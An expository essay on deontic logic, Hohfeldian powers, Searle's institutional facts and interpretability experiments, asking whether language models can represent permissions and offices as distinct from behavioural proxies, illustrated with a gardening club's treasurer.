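# Whether learned models can represent permissions, obligations and offices

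## Permissions, obligations, powers and offices

Clubs, companies, courts and states all rely on norms, which are rules or standards that make acts permitted, forbidden or obligatory in a community or system. The standing of an act or person under a norm, such as being permitted, forbidden, obligatory or authorised, is a *deontic status*. A learned model, such as a language model trained on text, gets its information about norms from what people do and write. Whether that is enough for it to represent a deontic status, and not just the patterns of behaviour that tend to accompany one, is partly a question about machine learning and partly a question in the philosophy of law. The philosophy has to come first because everyday words like "can", "right" and "authority" each cover several different things.

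Suppose the treasurer of a gardening club holds the password to the club's bank account, which contains £8,000. The bank's software will carry out any transfer she enters, but the club's rules allow her to pay out only up to £500 at a time without asking the committee. In three years she has never paid out more than £200. She also approves members' expense claims, and once she signs a claim, the club owes that member the money. At noon on a Saturday, the members vote her out.

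At five past twelve the password still works, so she can physically do everything she could before, and the record of what she usually does is unchanged. But she is no longer permitted to spend the club's money, and her signature on a claim form no longer puts the club in debt to anyone. Her habits were a poor guide to her permission even before the vote, because she was free to spend £500 and nothing in the ledger showed it. Someone who had only the ledger would guess a limit of around £200 and would have no reason to revise the guess after noon. Her spending record is a *statistical proxy*, a pattern that usually accompanies a deontic status but does not always match it.

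Programmers who build rules into software run into the same distinctions. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) describes eFLINT, a language for writing laws and contracts in a form a computer can check. The paper distinguishes between what an actor can physically do, what the norms permit, and institutional power. An actor uses institutional power when an action changes what people owe one another, as when signing a purchase agreement creates an obligation to pay. Ordinary access-control policies, which determine who can open which account, cannot directly express obligations or powers. The designers also wanted violations to be possible and visible within the system. It cannot simply block every breach, because people interpret the same rule differently and some duties require a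 person to act when no machine can make them.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Logicians write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and P*p* for "it is permitted that *p*", with ¬ for "not". Let *p* be "the treasurer files the accounts by March". The usual approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, takes O as basic and defines the rest from it:

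- P*p* = ¬O¬*p*. She may file by March if she has no obligation not to.
- F*p* = O¬*p*. Filing by March is forbidden if she has an obligation not to do it.

One can equally define obligation in terms of permission, as O*p* = ¬P¬*p*. For example, someone must file the accounts if they are not permitted to leave them unfiled. An act is optional when there is no obligation to do it and no obligation not to, like bringing a cake to a meeting.

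The standard system assumes that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, so every act is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. But someone who promises one friend to meet Jones today, and another friend not to, appears to have conflicting obligations, which the system rules out. If logicians drop the ban on conflicts but keep the other principles, a single conflict makes everything obligatory, so those who want to allow conflicts also have to weaken other parts of the system.

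These definitions copy the ones for necessity and possibility, and so does the usual way of giving them meaning. Some of the ways the world could be are acceptable by the norms in force. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world, and P*p* is true if *p* holds in at least one. The analogy fails in one important respect, because the actual world need not be an acceptable one. Whatever is necessary is the case, and whatever is the case is possible, but what is obligatory may not happen, and what happens may not be permitted. For example, required accounts sometimes go unfiled, and treasurers sometimes embezzle. The logic therefore doesn't let us infer "people may do this" from "people do this", or "they do" from "they must". Anyone who wants to infer norms from conduct needs a further premise and has to defend it.

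### Weak and strong permission

Georg Henrik von Wright, the Finnish philosopher at the centre of modern deontic logic, once held that permission is the absence of prohibition, but later gave up that view. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, he argued that nobody can list all possible acts, because new ones keep appearing. For example, he wrote that nobody could get drunk before people had learned to distil alcohol. Beer is much older than distillation, but his argument doesn't depend on this example. An authority that has never considered an act has not allowed it in the way that it allows something by a decision.

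He therefore distinguished two kinds of permission. An act is *weakly permitted* if nothing forbids it, and he did not count this kind of permission as a norm. An act is *strongly permitted* if nothing forbids it and the authority's norms cover it, roughly because the authority considered the act and decided to allow it, or because the permission follows from other norms the authority issued.

The treasurer's permission to spend up to £500 is a strong permission because a rule grants it. Paying a supplier in cryptocurrency is only weakly permitted if the rulebook doesn't mention cryptocurrency and has no general rule that covers it. The committee could therefore ban cryptocurrency payments without withdrawing any permission it had granted, but a ban on £400 payments would conflict with the existing rule, which someone would have to amend.

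Standard deontic logic cannot distinguish between not forbidding an act and permitting it, because it classes every act as obligatory, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of storing people's search data on a website, which may well have been legally undecided before any legislation on the matter. One repair is to add an operator meaning "according to this system", so that "the system does not forbid this act" and "the system permits this act" become separate statements.

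Many legal orders close the gap with a general principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Von Wright insisted that this principle is a further norm, which a system may or may not contain, and not a truth of logic. The reverse principle, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, can become inconsistent if it covers omissions as well as acts, because when no norm permits either doing something or refraining from it, both would be forbidden. It is consistent if it covers only acts. In a later chapter, *Norms of Higher Order*, he found something like this reverse principle the more natural reading for people who make rules under someone else's authority, who would then have only the competence a superior had given them.

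If a rulebook doesn't mention hats, members may probably wear them, but if it doesn't mention whether the treasurer may raise the membership fee on her own, she probably may not. The text is silent in both cases, so anyone trying to learn norms from a rulebook has to get the principle for interpreting silence from somewhere else.

Strong permissions also work as exceptions. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) defines an obligation with exceptions as one that follows from the obligating rules when there is no strong permission to the contrary. For example, a club might have a rule that nobody may spend its money and another that the treasurer may spend up to £500. Weak permission, which is only the absence of a prohibition, could not create this exception because the first rule prohibits the spending.

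Permissions also differ in how much protection they carry. In von Wright's terms, a bare toleration means only that the authority will not interfere. A right adds a prohibition on others hindering the act, and a claim adds a command that others make it possible. If a constitution grants a right to work and no employer has a job for Mr X, nobody has hindered him, but he has no way to use his right. Von Wright was prepared to accept that a permission, understood as a promise of non-interference, reduces to an obligation on the authority. It is therefore debatable whether permission is a basic notion, but it is much harder to deny that an explicit permission differs from silence.

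### Duties and powers

When the treasurer signs an expense claim, she creates a debt, an act that neither "must" nor "may" describes. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld gave the classic account of such acts in the early twentieth century. He found that lawyers used the word "right" for four different relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, a claim corresponds to another person's duty, and a privilege (a liberty to act) to another person's lack of a claim. A power corresponds to another person's liability, meaning that their legal position can be changed, and an immunity to another person's inability to change one's legal position. Duties and privileges determine what people must or may do, while powers and immunities determine who can change those duties and privileges. Parliament exercises a power when it enacts a statute, as does anyone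 who makes a will.

Having a power is different from having permission to use it. Under the old English rule of market overt, a thief had no permission to sell stolen goods, but a sale in an open market could still make the buyer their owner. An act can also be permitted but void. A man who signs his will without witnesses breaks no law, but where the law requires witnesses, his estate passes as if the will did not exist.

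The same distinction can be easy to miss in a club's rules. Suppose a club limits expense claims to £500. It could write "The treasurer must not approve a claim above £500" or "A claim above £500 has no effect until the committee approves it." If the treasurer signs a £600 claim under the first rule, she is in breach, but the club may well owe the money anyway. Under the second, the club owes nothing, and she may have done nothing wrong. If she never signs a claim above £500, the club's ledger will be the same under both rules.

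Hohfeld tied powers to voluntary acts that change legal relations, which seems too broad. A man who smashes a shop window acquires a duty to pay for it, but nobody would say he exercised a legal power. Requiring that the person intend the legal change does not quite solve the problem, since a homeless person may commit a crime in order to get a place in prison. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that an act exercises a power only if the law attaches the effect to it because people can reasonably be expected to do such a thing just for the sake of that effect. Signing a contract meets this test, but smashing a window does not. If Raz is right, a complete description of an act and its consequences is not enough to determine whether anyone exercised a power, because that also depends on why the law connects the two.

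In *Norms of Higher Order*, von Wright tried to use fewer concepts by treating the delegation of power as a higher-level permission. A superior permits a city magistrate to issue traffic regulations, and a regulation is valid when some higher norm permitted its issuing. This works well enough for magistrates but fits the market-overt thief badly, since nobody permitted the thief's sale. Von Wright, however, was writing only about the power to issue norms, and a thief issues none. Van Binsbergen and colleagues keep permission and power separate because an actor who lacks a permission does not necessarily lack the power. Their approach seems safer. It requires one more concept, but it can describe both the thief and the magistrate.

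### Offices

An *office* is a position that gives powers and duties to whoever holds it. The power to sign expense claims belonged to the office of treasurer, so the woman who lost the vote had it only while she was treasurer. Her successor has it from the moment of election, even if the bank takes a few days to issue a new password. Until the password arrives, the former treasurer can still move the money although she is no longer permitted to, and her successor is permitted to but has no access.

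People enter and leave an office through exercises of power, here the members' vote. A constitutive rule, which is a rule that creates a status, makes a show of hands count as a removal. Von Wright described issuing or cancelling a norm as an act that changes which statements are true. The statement that this woman may pay out £500 is true before noon and false afterwards, though nothing about her has changed and she may not have been in the room. He also noticed that "cancelling" can mean either that a permission lapses or that a prohibition replaces it. In a club with a general ban on spending, the result is much the same, because once her permission lapses the ban applies to her as it does to everyone else.

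### Norms and statements about norms

In *Norms Language and Truth*, von Wright used the sentence "You may park your car in front of my house" to show that the same words can either give permission or report that something is permitted. A householder who says it to a visitor may be giving permission. The permission is a norm, and it makes no sense to ask whether the sentence is true. But she may also be telling the visitor what the parking regulations are, in which case she could be mistaken. She is then stating a *normative proposition*, a statement that a given norm holds in a given system, which is true or false depending on whether the norm exists.

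Grammar does not reliably distinguish norms from descriptions. Von Wright quotes a clause of the Finnish constitution under which the president assumes office on 1 March after the election. The clause reads like a description of what presidents do, but it is a prescription. Lorini and Moroni (2026), in *Normative Information*, explain the difference by asking whether the words or the world should change when the two disagree. If a map does not match the streets, someone should correct the map, but if LEGO bricks do not match the picture on the box, someone should rearrange the bricks. Norms are like the picture on the box, and on this view they cannot be true or false.

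A normative proposition also needs to specify an authority. Åqvist (2008) reports the view of the legal theorists Alchourrón and Bulygin that such propositions concern what a particular authority has made obligatory, permitted or prohibited. "Permitted" without qualification is shorthand for "permitted by a particular authority". It can be true both that a club permits a payment and that the state prohibits it.

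The view that norms are neither true nor false leads to a puzzle known as Jørgensen's dilemma. If only true or false sentences can follow from one another, no norm should follow from any other, yet some plainly seem to. In *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, Risto Hilpinen answers that granting a permission and reporting one are two ways of uttering the same proposition, which can be true or false. Someone with the right standing makes "you may spend £500" true by saying it, whereas a bystander's statement is true only if the norms already in place permit the spending. This account lets norms follow from one another while preserving the practical difference between the two speakers.

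Because of that difference, a learned model could hold many true beliefs about a community's norms while issuing none and accepting none, just as a historian can state correctly what Roman law allowed a slave owner to do without approving of it. Knowing a rule does not require accepting it as a standard for one's own conduct, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. A good score on questions about rules is therefore evidence about what a model represents, but rather weak evidence about what it will do. A chatbot on a council website that produces the words "you may park here" is at best reporting a permission, unless someone with the relevant power has authorised it to grant one.

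Three questions about such models need separate answers. The first is whether a model can represent a deontic status, such as the treasurer's authority to make payments, and not merely the payments she makes. The second is what data it could learn this from, since the minutes of the meeting and perhaps some emails record the vote, but the ledger does not. The third is what somebody has to supply explicitly, as stated rules or as a current record of who holds which office. A model might be able to represent the difference between a treasurer and a former treasurer and still approve her payment at five past twelve, because nobody had given it the result of the vote.

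## What it would take for a model to represent a status

Any language model represents the treasurer's authority in a loose sense of "represent", since something inside it will differ between a text about a treasurer and a text about a plumber. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter reading, on which a pattern of activity inside a system represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the pattern can be wrong about the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out Harding's account but drops the last condition, on the grounds that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself.

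On a workable definition, a model represents a deontic status if it has an internal state that changes with the status even when the usual signs of it stay the same, if that state drives the model's answers, and if the state can be mistaken. The last condition is worth keeping because it gives a tester something to look for. If someone forges minutes in which the members remove the treasurer, a model that represents her status should be consistently wrong about her spending, her signature and her successor. This definition requires less than understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, question whether even an internal model that tracks states and predicts consequences would amount to human understanding.

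Representing a status differs from tracking a statistical proxy for it. A feature X of the data is a proxy for a status S if knowing X improves a guess about S, so that P(S | X) differs from P(S), but two cases can have the same X and a different S. Suppose that, of 1,000 payments from many clubs, serving treasurers made 970 and people who had just lost the office made 30. The rule "whoever usually pays is authorised to pay" is right 97% of the time but wrong about every former treasurer. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a model represents authority, and a tester has to look at cases where the proxy predicts the wrong status.

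Wording can also be a proxy for obligation. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) found that adding words such as "must" and "should" made language models more likely to judge that a sentence expressed an obligation. "The treasurer must be tired of chasing receipts" contains "must" but expresses no obligation.

### Four tests

A fair test gives the model the club's rulebook, ledger and minutes. Nobody could work out the result of a vote from the ledger alone, so if a model fails because it lacks the minutes, the failure is not evidence about what it can represent.

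The *separation* test uses cases where status and frequency differ. Suppose the treasurer is allowed to pay out £400 but never has, and committee members regularly take home the club's compost, which the rules forbid. The model should answer that the payment is allowed but unlikely, and that taking compost is forbidden but common. A model that relied on frequency would get both statuses wrong. The test also needs the questions about likelihood, because a model that predicted conduct from the rules alone would get the statuses right and the conduct wrong.

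The *inference* test checks whether the model can also work out a status's consequences. If the treasurer has the power to approve expense claims, her signature on a £90 claim on Friday creates a debt, the debt survives her removal on Saturday, and her successor acquires the same power. None of this follows if she merely has a habit of signing claims. The test works better with an invented office, such as a "compost warden" who may release up to nine sacks. A model that relied on word associations might have picked up the right sentences about treasurers from its training text, but it would have no such sentences about compost wardens to draw on.

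In the *update* test, the ledger stays the same and the model receives the minutes of Saturday's vote. It should now answer that the treasurer may not spend the club's money and that her signature no longer binds the club, but that her password still works and Friday's debt stands. A model that relied on her past conduct would answer as it did before. A model that had learned to react to words like "vote" and "remove" would change its answers, so the tester also needs almost identically worded minutes in which the motion to remove her fails by one vote and she remains treasurer.

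The *use* test changes the network's internal state. If part of that state carries the information that she is in office, then changing it to "removed", without changing the text, should change all the answers that depend on her office but not the answer about the password. If it carried only a proxy, such as how often her name appears next to payments, changing it might do nothing, or might shift answers about what she usually does. It might also push every answer towards "no", which is why the question about the password is a useful control.

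A model could pass any one of these tests by a shortcut, such as handling the £400 payment by comparing two numbers in the prompt. It is much harder to think of a single shortcut that would pass all four.

### True in principle or merely common

No published study appears to have run all four tests on an office. The closest experiment on separation, in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024), concerns kinds of things. It started from the sentences "tigers are striped" and "cars have radios". Both are true in general, but tigers are striped because they are tigers, while radios are just common in cars. Psychologists call the first link *principled* and the second *statistical*. Since the two sentences have the same form, some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn the difference from associations between words.

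The researchers had 84 people in the United States rate 208 such sentences between them, on a scale from −3 for completely false to +3 for completely true. "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and "because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" scored 2.6. The same change of wording lowered the rating of the sentence about airplanes and passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. The participants also estimated how common each property was. When the researchers held prevalence fixed in a regression, people's "because" ratings still distinguished principled properties from statistical ones.

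For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, the study compared the model's numerical encodings of the noun and the property. The encodings of "airplanes" and "have wings" were more similar than those of "airplanes" and "have passengers", but the difference between principled and statistical properties largely disappeared when prevalence was held fixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could answer questions, so they received the same rating instructions as the people, 15 times per sentence. With prevalence held fixed, GPT-3.5's ratings were barely related to the type of property (t = 2.05, p = 0.04), while GPT-4's were strongly related to it (t = 5.18, p < 0.00001). Item by item, GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61, compared with 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.21 and 0.28 for the BERT-type models.

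Some of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 may come from the change of method, since comparing encodings and asking questions measure different things. Developers had also trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer questions, so the study doesn't quite show that a model can learn to separate "true because of what the thing is" from "true of most of them" from the statistics of ordinary text alone. Still, it is good evidence that a trained model can make the distinction. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it would be surprising if its successors had lost this ability.

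However, a principled truth about a kind is not an obligation. People say that a dog "should" have four legs, but a dog with three has not broken a rule, and a committee cannot change what dogs are like by voting. Permissions differ even more from such truths. "Treasurers may spend up to £500" is not a generalisation about what treasurers do, even in principle, and it can be true of a club whose treasurers never spend anything. The study therefore bears on separation from frequency, but not on inference, updating or use.

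*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 697 scenarios in which two candidates have identical qualifications and differ only in attributes such as race, gender or class. It asked six models who was *likely* to be selected and who *should* be. It took equal treatment as the right answer to the "should" question, and scored each model by subtracting its rate of equal verdicts under "likely" from its rate under "should". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52, so both often predicted unequal treatment that they did not recommend. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14.

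GPT-5.5 may be able to tell the questions apart despite its score. In 255 scenarios the "should" prompt also included an instruction to select one candidate, and without that instruction GPT-5.5 scored +0.02. It tended to give equal verdicts to both questions, which could be a habit of caution. The scores also depended on wording. In a simplified prompt, removing single trigger words moved a model's average by up to 0.46, though it never changed the sign. In these scenarios, "should" is a question of fairness that no rulebook settles, whereas a club's rules settle whether its treasurer may pay out £400.

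Norms can also pull a model's answers away from what is typical. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a hundred people's weekly hours, with a grade for each. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but when they asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers shifted from the average towards the hours with the best grades. Later training can have a related effect. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model trained to predict text and a version that its developer had trained further to give responses people approve of. On 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, where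 people behave more as textbooks recommend, the further-trained model predicted better by a ratio of about four to one.

"Normative" in that study means socially approved or rational by the standards of game theory, which is not the same as obligatory. But the finding is relevant to the compost example, because a model trained to be agreeable may give the correct answer that members are not allowed to take the compost and then underestimate how many do.

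### Reading and changing a network's internal state

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or part of a word in the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, each list has 3,584 numbers. *Probing* means training a small classifier to read a property off these numbers without changing the network. If **h** is the list of activations, the simplest probe uses weights **w** and a constant *b*, chosen so that **w**·**h** + *b* is positive when the treasurer is in office and negative when she is not.

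An *intervention* changes the activations while the model is running. A researcher can add a vector, so that **h** becomes **h** + α**v**, where **v** points from "removed" to "in office" and α sets the strength. The researcher can also delete the part of **h** that lies along **v**, or replace it with the corresponding part from another text. If the model's answers then change as they would after a real change of status, they probably depend partly on the state.

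A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that critics have also asked whether a probe sometimes learns the task itself instead of finding something the network had already encoded. With norms, a probe can also succeed by detecting a single word, such as "former" if every text about a former treasurer contains it.

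Direct evidence on permissions is thin, and most of it does not separate the permission from the wording used to state it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave three models the same query under the permissions of different company departments, such as finance and legal. The activations formed a cluster for each department, though a straight boundary could not always separate them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, put a user's access level in the instructions to a model that was answering questions about hospital records. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 directions out of a possible 3,584 captured 80% of the resulting variation in activations. Different permissions came with different instructions, so the clusters may partly reflect the wording. A better design would phrase each permission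 in many ways and check whether the activations group by permission rather than by phrasing.

Sun and colleagues also tested an adjustment within the permission-related directions. With the rules in its instructions, Qwen2.5-7B still disclosed restricted information in 42.2% of cases, and the adjustment cut this to 2.5%. In Llama 3.1 8B the rate fell from 9.0% to zero. These are large effects, but the researchers had trained the adjustments on examples of compliant answers. They showed that an engineer can install a control at that point in the network, but not that the unmodified model used those directions to decide what to disclose. Qwen's 42.2% disclosure rate before the adjustment suggests that its internal distinction between permissions often failed to control what it wrote.

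*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) examined something closer to a verdict of "permitted" or "forbidden". Shi asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether everyday acts were acceptable, sometimes citing a rule and sometimes asking about the consequences. Shi found one direction in the activations for the framing of the question and another for whether the act was acceptable, with almost no correlation between the two. Adding either direction to the activations shifted the models' answers, but deleting both had almost no selective effect, so the models did not depend on them.

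The probe for framing was right on every test question that shared the training templates. On 32 newly written questions it got 19 right, which random guessing could easily match, while a simple keyword search got 24. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed. The labels for the acts also came from general moral benchmarks, so the study does not distinguish "acceptable" from "permitted by this club".

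The intervention evidence is better for "authority", which in these studies means the credibility of a source. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) compares prompts saying that the grass was "definitely purple" with prompts saying that there was "an unverified rumor" that it was. Models accepted the false claim more often when it was stated confidently. Exchanging the authority-related part of the activations between matching prompts narrowed this gap by 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model, while random exchanges had almost no effect. The models therefore used the authority-related state within this one task.

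The same study shows that a probe can work across tasks without establishing that the model relies on the direction it finds. A direction learned from facts about American states distinguished confident from doubtful claims about countries almost perfectly, and one learned from facts about countries did the same for states. Yet changing the activations along these directions at any single layer shifted behaviour by at most 0.038, compared with more than 0.45 for the original change of wording.

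*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) attributed wrong answers either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed expertise. In three families of models, deleting the direction for sources reduced acceptance of the source's wrong answers by 65 to 80 percentage points. In Qwen3.5, deleting the direction for users reduced acceptance by only about 11 points. In Gemma-4, a direction tracked whether an endorsement was present but did not reliably control the answers. These experiments test whether a model uses a representation far more convincingly than a probe could. However, they concern credibility, and a credible source may have no power, just as the club's accountant may be the best person to ask about its finances but have no power to spend its money.

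An intervention that works in one context may not work in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an intervention that shifted answers about chakras one way in an empty prompt and the opposite way after a long conversation. A model's representation of an office has to last through a long document, so the use test needs repeating at several points after the vote.

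The nearest internal evidence on whether models distinguish what is rare from what is ruled out is about physical possibility. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared events such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and "yesterday" (inconceivable). They took the average difference in activations between pairs of categories, using sentences about equally frequent in text, and applied the resulting vectors to sentences from other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors sorted the sentences at least as well as the model's probability for each sentence did, and often much better. They also found some preliminary evidence that adding the vectors changed what the models wrote.

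Models can therefore encode the difference between what is impossible and what rarely comes up. Forbidden acts are probably harder for them to learn about than impossible ones, because people do forbidden things every day and write about them.

### Whether statistics can ever be enough

A sceptic may say that none of these results could settle the matter, because a language model learns only correlations between words, however many it learns. The usual reply is that the best way to predict data is often to encode whatever produced it. Suppose a model in training has to predict a club's correspondence, in which the minutes of a vote are followed by a letter to the bank about "our former treasurer", a rejected expense claim and a cheque with a new signature. A model that kept track of who held the office would predict all of this better than one that had learned only how often each name appears.

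Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a board. Probes could read the position of the pieces off its activations. When Li's team altered the encoded position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) discuss this case in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and point out that if representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, nothing special prevents a language model from doing it. The interventions on Othello-GPT also meet Harding's stricter demand that the system use the information.

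Othello-GPT is an encouraging example because a legal move is a kind of permission. But its main training set came from a program that chose at random among the legal moves, so the games contained no illegal moves and no legal move was systematically avoided. What players did matched what they were permitted to do about as closely as it can. The match is looser for treasurers, who sometimes embezzle and often stay well below their limits.

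Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, defend a more general version of the reply. They argue that a scientific model can represent what could or must happen in a system without representing the mechanism, and that sustained success at prediction is evidence that it does. They also give the strongest counterexample to relying on prediction alone. The best Earth-centred models of the heavens predicted the planets' positions to several significant figures but got the arrangement of the solar system wrong. Exposing the mistake took a different kind of observation, such as the full set of phases that Venus shows because it orbits the Sun inside the Earth's orbit.

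Asking what a model can do when circumstances change is therefore more useful than arguing over whether it "really" represents anything. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to the debate over whether generative models simulate the world or merely produce plausible output. Its criteria include whether a model's predictions respond correctly to interventions and respect the constraints of the domain, which in social settings include norms.

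The sceptic is still right about some data, because training a model to predict pushes it to encode a distinction only if the distinction affects what it has to predict. If the treasurer never signs a large claim, nobody can tell from the ledger whether the rules forbid her to sign one or make her signature on it void, and a model could predict every entry without encoding either rule.

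## Institutions as systems of constitutive rules

A ledger of payments may not be enough to determine a treasurer's powers. The American philosopher John Searle gave the most influential account of what such powers consist of. He held that a treasurer has her powers because people recognise her as treasurer, and that they could not do this without language. If he was right, what people write and say should give a learner better evidence of those powers than what they pay.

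### Brute and institutional facts

Searle (2018) begins by distinguishing two kinds of rule. A *regulative rule*, such as "drive on the right", governs something people could do without the rule. A *constitutive rule* helps to create the activity it governs. Without the rules of chess, people could still push pieces around a board, but nobody could put a king in check. Regulative rules usually take the form of a command, while constitutive rules usually take the form "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, a move to an adjacent square counts as a legal move for a king but not for a knight.

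The distinction between kinds of rules leads to one between kinds of facts. The Earth's distance from the Sun is a *brute fact*, which would hold even if there were no people. It is an *institutional fact* that Searle was a professor at Berkeley, because this required a university, professorships and the rules that create them. Institutional facts depend on human attitudes, but they are not matters of opinion. A $20 bill would not be money if nobody accepted it as money, yet someone who takes it for a $50 bill is wrong. A model's answer about an institutional fact can therefore be right or wrong, just like its answer about a brute fact.

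### Statuses that carry rights and duties

A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but a banknote can buy things only because people accept it as money. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, calls the banknote's role a *status function*, which a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. In one of his examples, discussed in Smith and Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), a tribe builds a wall around its territory, and the wall slowly decays into a line of stones. The stones could not keep anyone out, but they still mark the boundary as long as the tribe and its neighbours treat them as the boundary. This acceptance, or *collective recognition*, need not involve approval, so someone who voted to keep the old treasurer can still recognise the new one.

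According to Searle, the point of a status is the rights and duties that come with it. The president of the United States, for example, may veto legislation and has to report to Congress on the state of the union. Searle calls all such rights, duties and permissions "deontic powers", using "power" much more broadly than Hohfeld does. These powers give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they feel like doing. Because Searle had promised to give a lecture, he had a reason to give it even if he would rather have gone to a museum.

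These reasons are also distinct from what anyone intends or expects. Donohue (2020), in *Social Ontology and Social Normativity*, describes a woman who borrows a drill and promises to return it by Friday. If she decides to keep it, she still has an obligation to return it, even if an observer correctly predicts that she never will. Donohue explains the obligation by a shared prescription and people's readiness to monitor and punish one another, which gives sanctions a larger role than they have in Searle's account.

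### From ink to a duty to pay

Searle argues that the simple rule "X counts as Y in C" can explain a government or a bank because people can apply it repeatedly, with the Y of one step becoming the X of the next. In his example, certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract and the contract as a marriage.

Suppose the gardening club's treasurer signs an agreement to rent a shed for £300 a year:

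| X | counts as Y | in context C |
|---|---|---|
| Ink marks on paper | her signature | she makes them deliberately at the foot of the agreement |
| Her signature | the club's acceptance of the landlord's offer | she is treasurer, and the rules let the treasurer sign for rents up to £500 |
| The club's acceptance | a contract | the landlord has made a definite offer, and the law treats such agreements as binding |
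| The contract | a duty to pay £300 and a right to use the shed | the rental year has begun |

The ink is the only brute fact here. Applying the formula also relies on other rules, because "treasurer", "club", "landlord" and "£300" all name statuses that depend on them. If the members vote the treasurer out and she then signs an identical agreement, the ink still counts as her signature but no longer as the club's acceptance, at least when the landlord knows about the vote. A program that had only a scan of the page could confirm whose signature it was, but not whether there was a contract.

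### Making something so by declaring it

Searle connects this theory to his earlier work on speech acts, the things people do by speaking. He writes a speech act as F(*p*), where *p* is its content and F is its force. "You will leave the room" can be a prediction or an order, and the two have the same *p* but a different F. Statements are supposed to fit the world, whereas orders and promises are supposed to get the world to fit the words.

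A *declaration* makes something true by representing it as true. When the chair says "the meeting is adjourned", she adjourns the meeting by representing it as adjourned. She is not reporting an earlier adjournment or ordering anyone to adjourn. Searle claimed that people create and maintain all institutional facts through representations of this kind.

Many of these representations are informal. If friends say "we'd better not decide anything until Sally gets here", they are treating Sally as the boss, although no rule makes her so. The representations that maintain a status are often even more casual. Someone who introduces the president to Congress as the president reinforces his position a little. Revolutionaries in Russia insisted on "comrade" because the old forms of address helped maintain the old statuses.

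Searle points out that anyone who speaks English can make a statement, because the meaning of the words is sufficient for that, but that making someone president or declaring war requires more than the right words. A passer-by who looks into a meeting and says "the meeting is adjourned" does not adjourn it.

### Is the distinction between rules only verbal?

Several critics have argued that Searle's two kinds of rule are one kind described in two ways. Morin, in *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, shows how easily a rule of one form can be restated in the other. "Drive on the right" becomes "not driving on the right counts as an infraction", and the rule about knights becomes an instruction for moving them. Most rules, he argues, imply statuses, rights and duties, including many that do not look constitutive. A rule gets its effect from its spread through a population. If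 he decides to call the top-left key on his keyboard Jacqueline, his rule has a perfect constitutive form but no social consequences.

Searle could accept most of this, since he also thought declarations work only if other people go along with them. But Morin's point counts against the idea that the form of a rule explains its power.

In *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, Hindriks agrees that the distinction is linguistic but denies that statuses are just a way of talking. On his "status account", describing an institution takes two rules. A constitutive rule states the conditions for having a status, as in "in the United States, bills issued by the Federal Reserve are money". A *status rule* states what the status allows or requires, as in "money is a means of exchange". A regulative rule connects the conditions directly to the consequences without naming the status.

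Hindriks imagines a society with the rule that whoever first occupies a piece of land, for instance by fencing it, has the exclusive right to use it. Nobody there has a word for "owner". He argues that the society still has a simple form of property, and that an anthropologist who introduced a word for it would be naming something that already existed, as physicists did with electrons. He and others later tried to reduce constitutive rules entirely to regulative ones by translating terms like "owner" in this way, but Searle resisted the reduction.

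Even if the name of an office is dispensable, it can greatly reduce the number of rules needed. Suppose a club has five ways of becoming treasurer, such as election or emergency appointment, and the treasurer has 20 powers and duties. Linking each route directly to each power or duty takes 5 × 20 = 100 rules. If five rules instead say who counts as "treasurer" and 20 more give the treasurer each power or duty, 5 + 20 = 25 are enough. For a similar reason, a model might learn to encode the office as a single internal state, but this is a conjecture and not part of Hindriks's argument.

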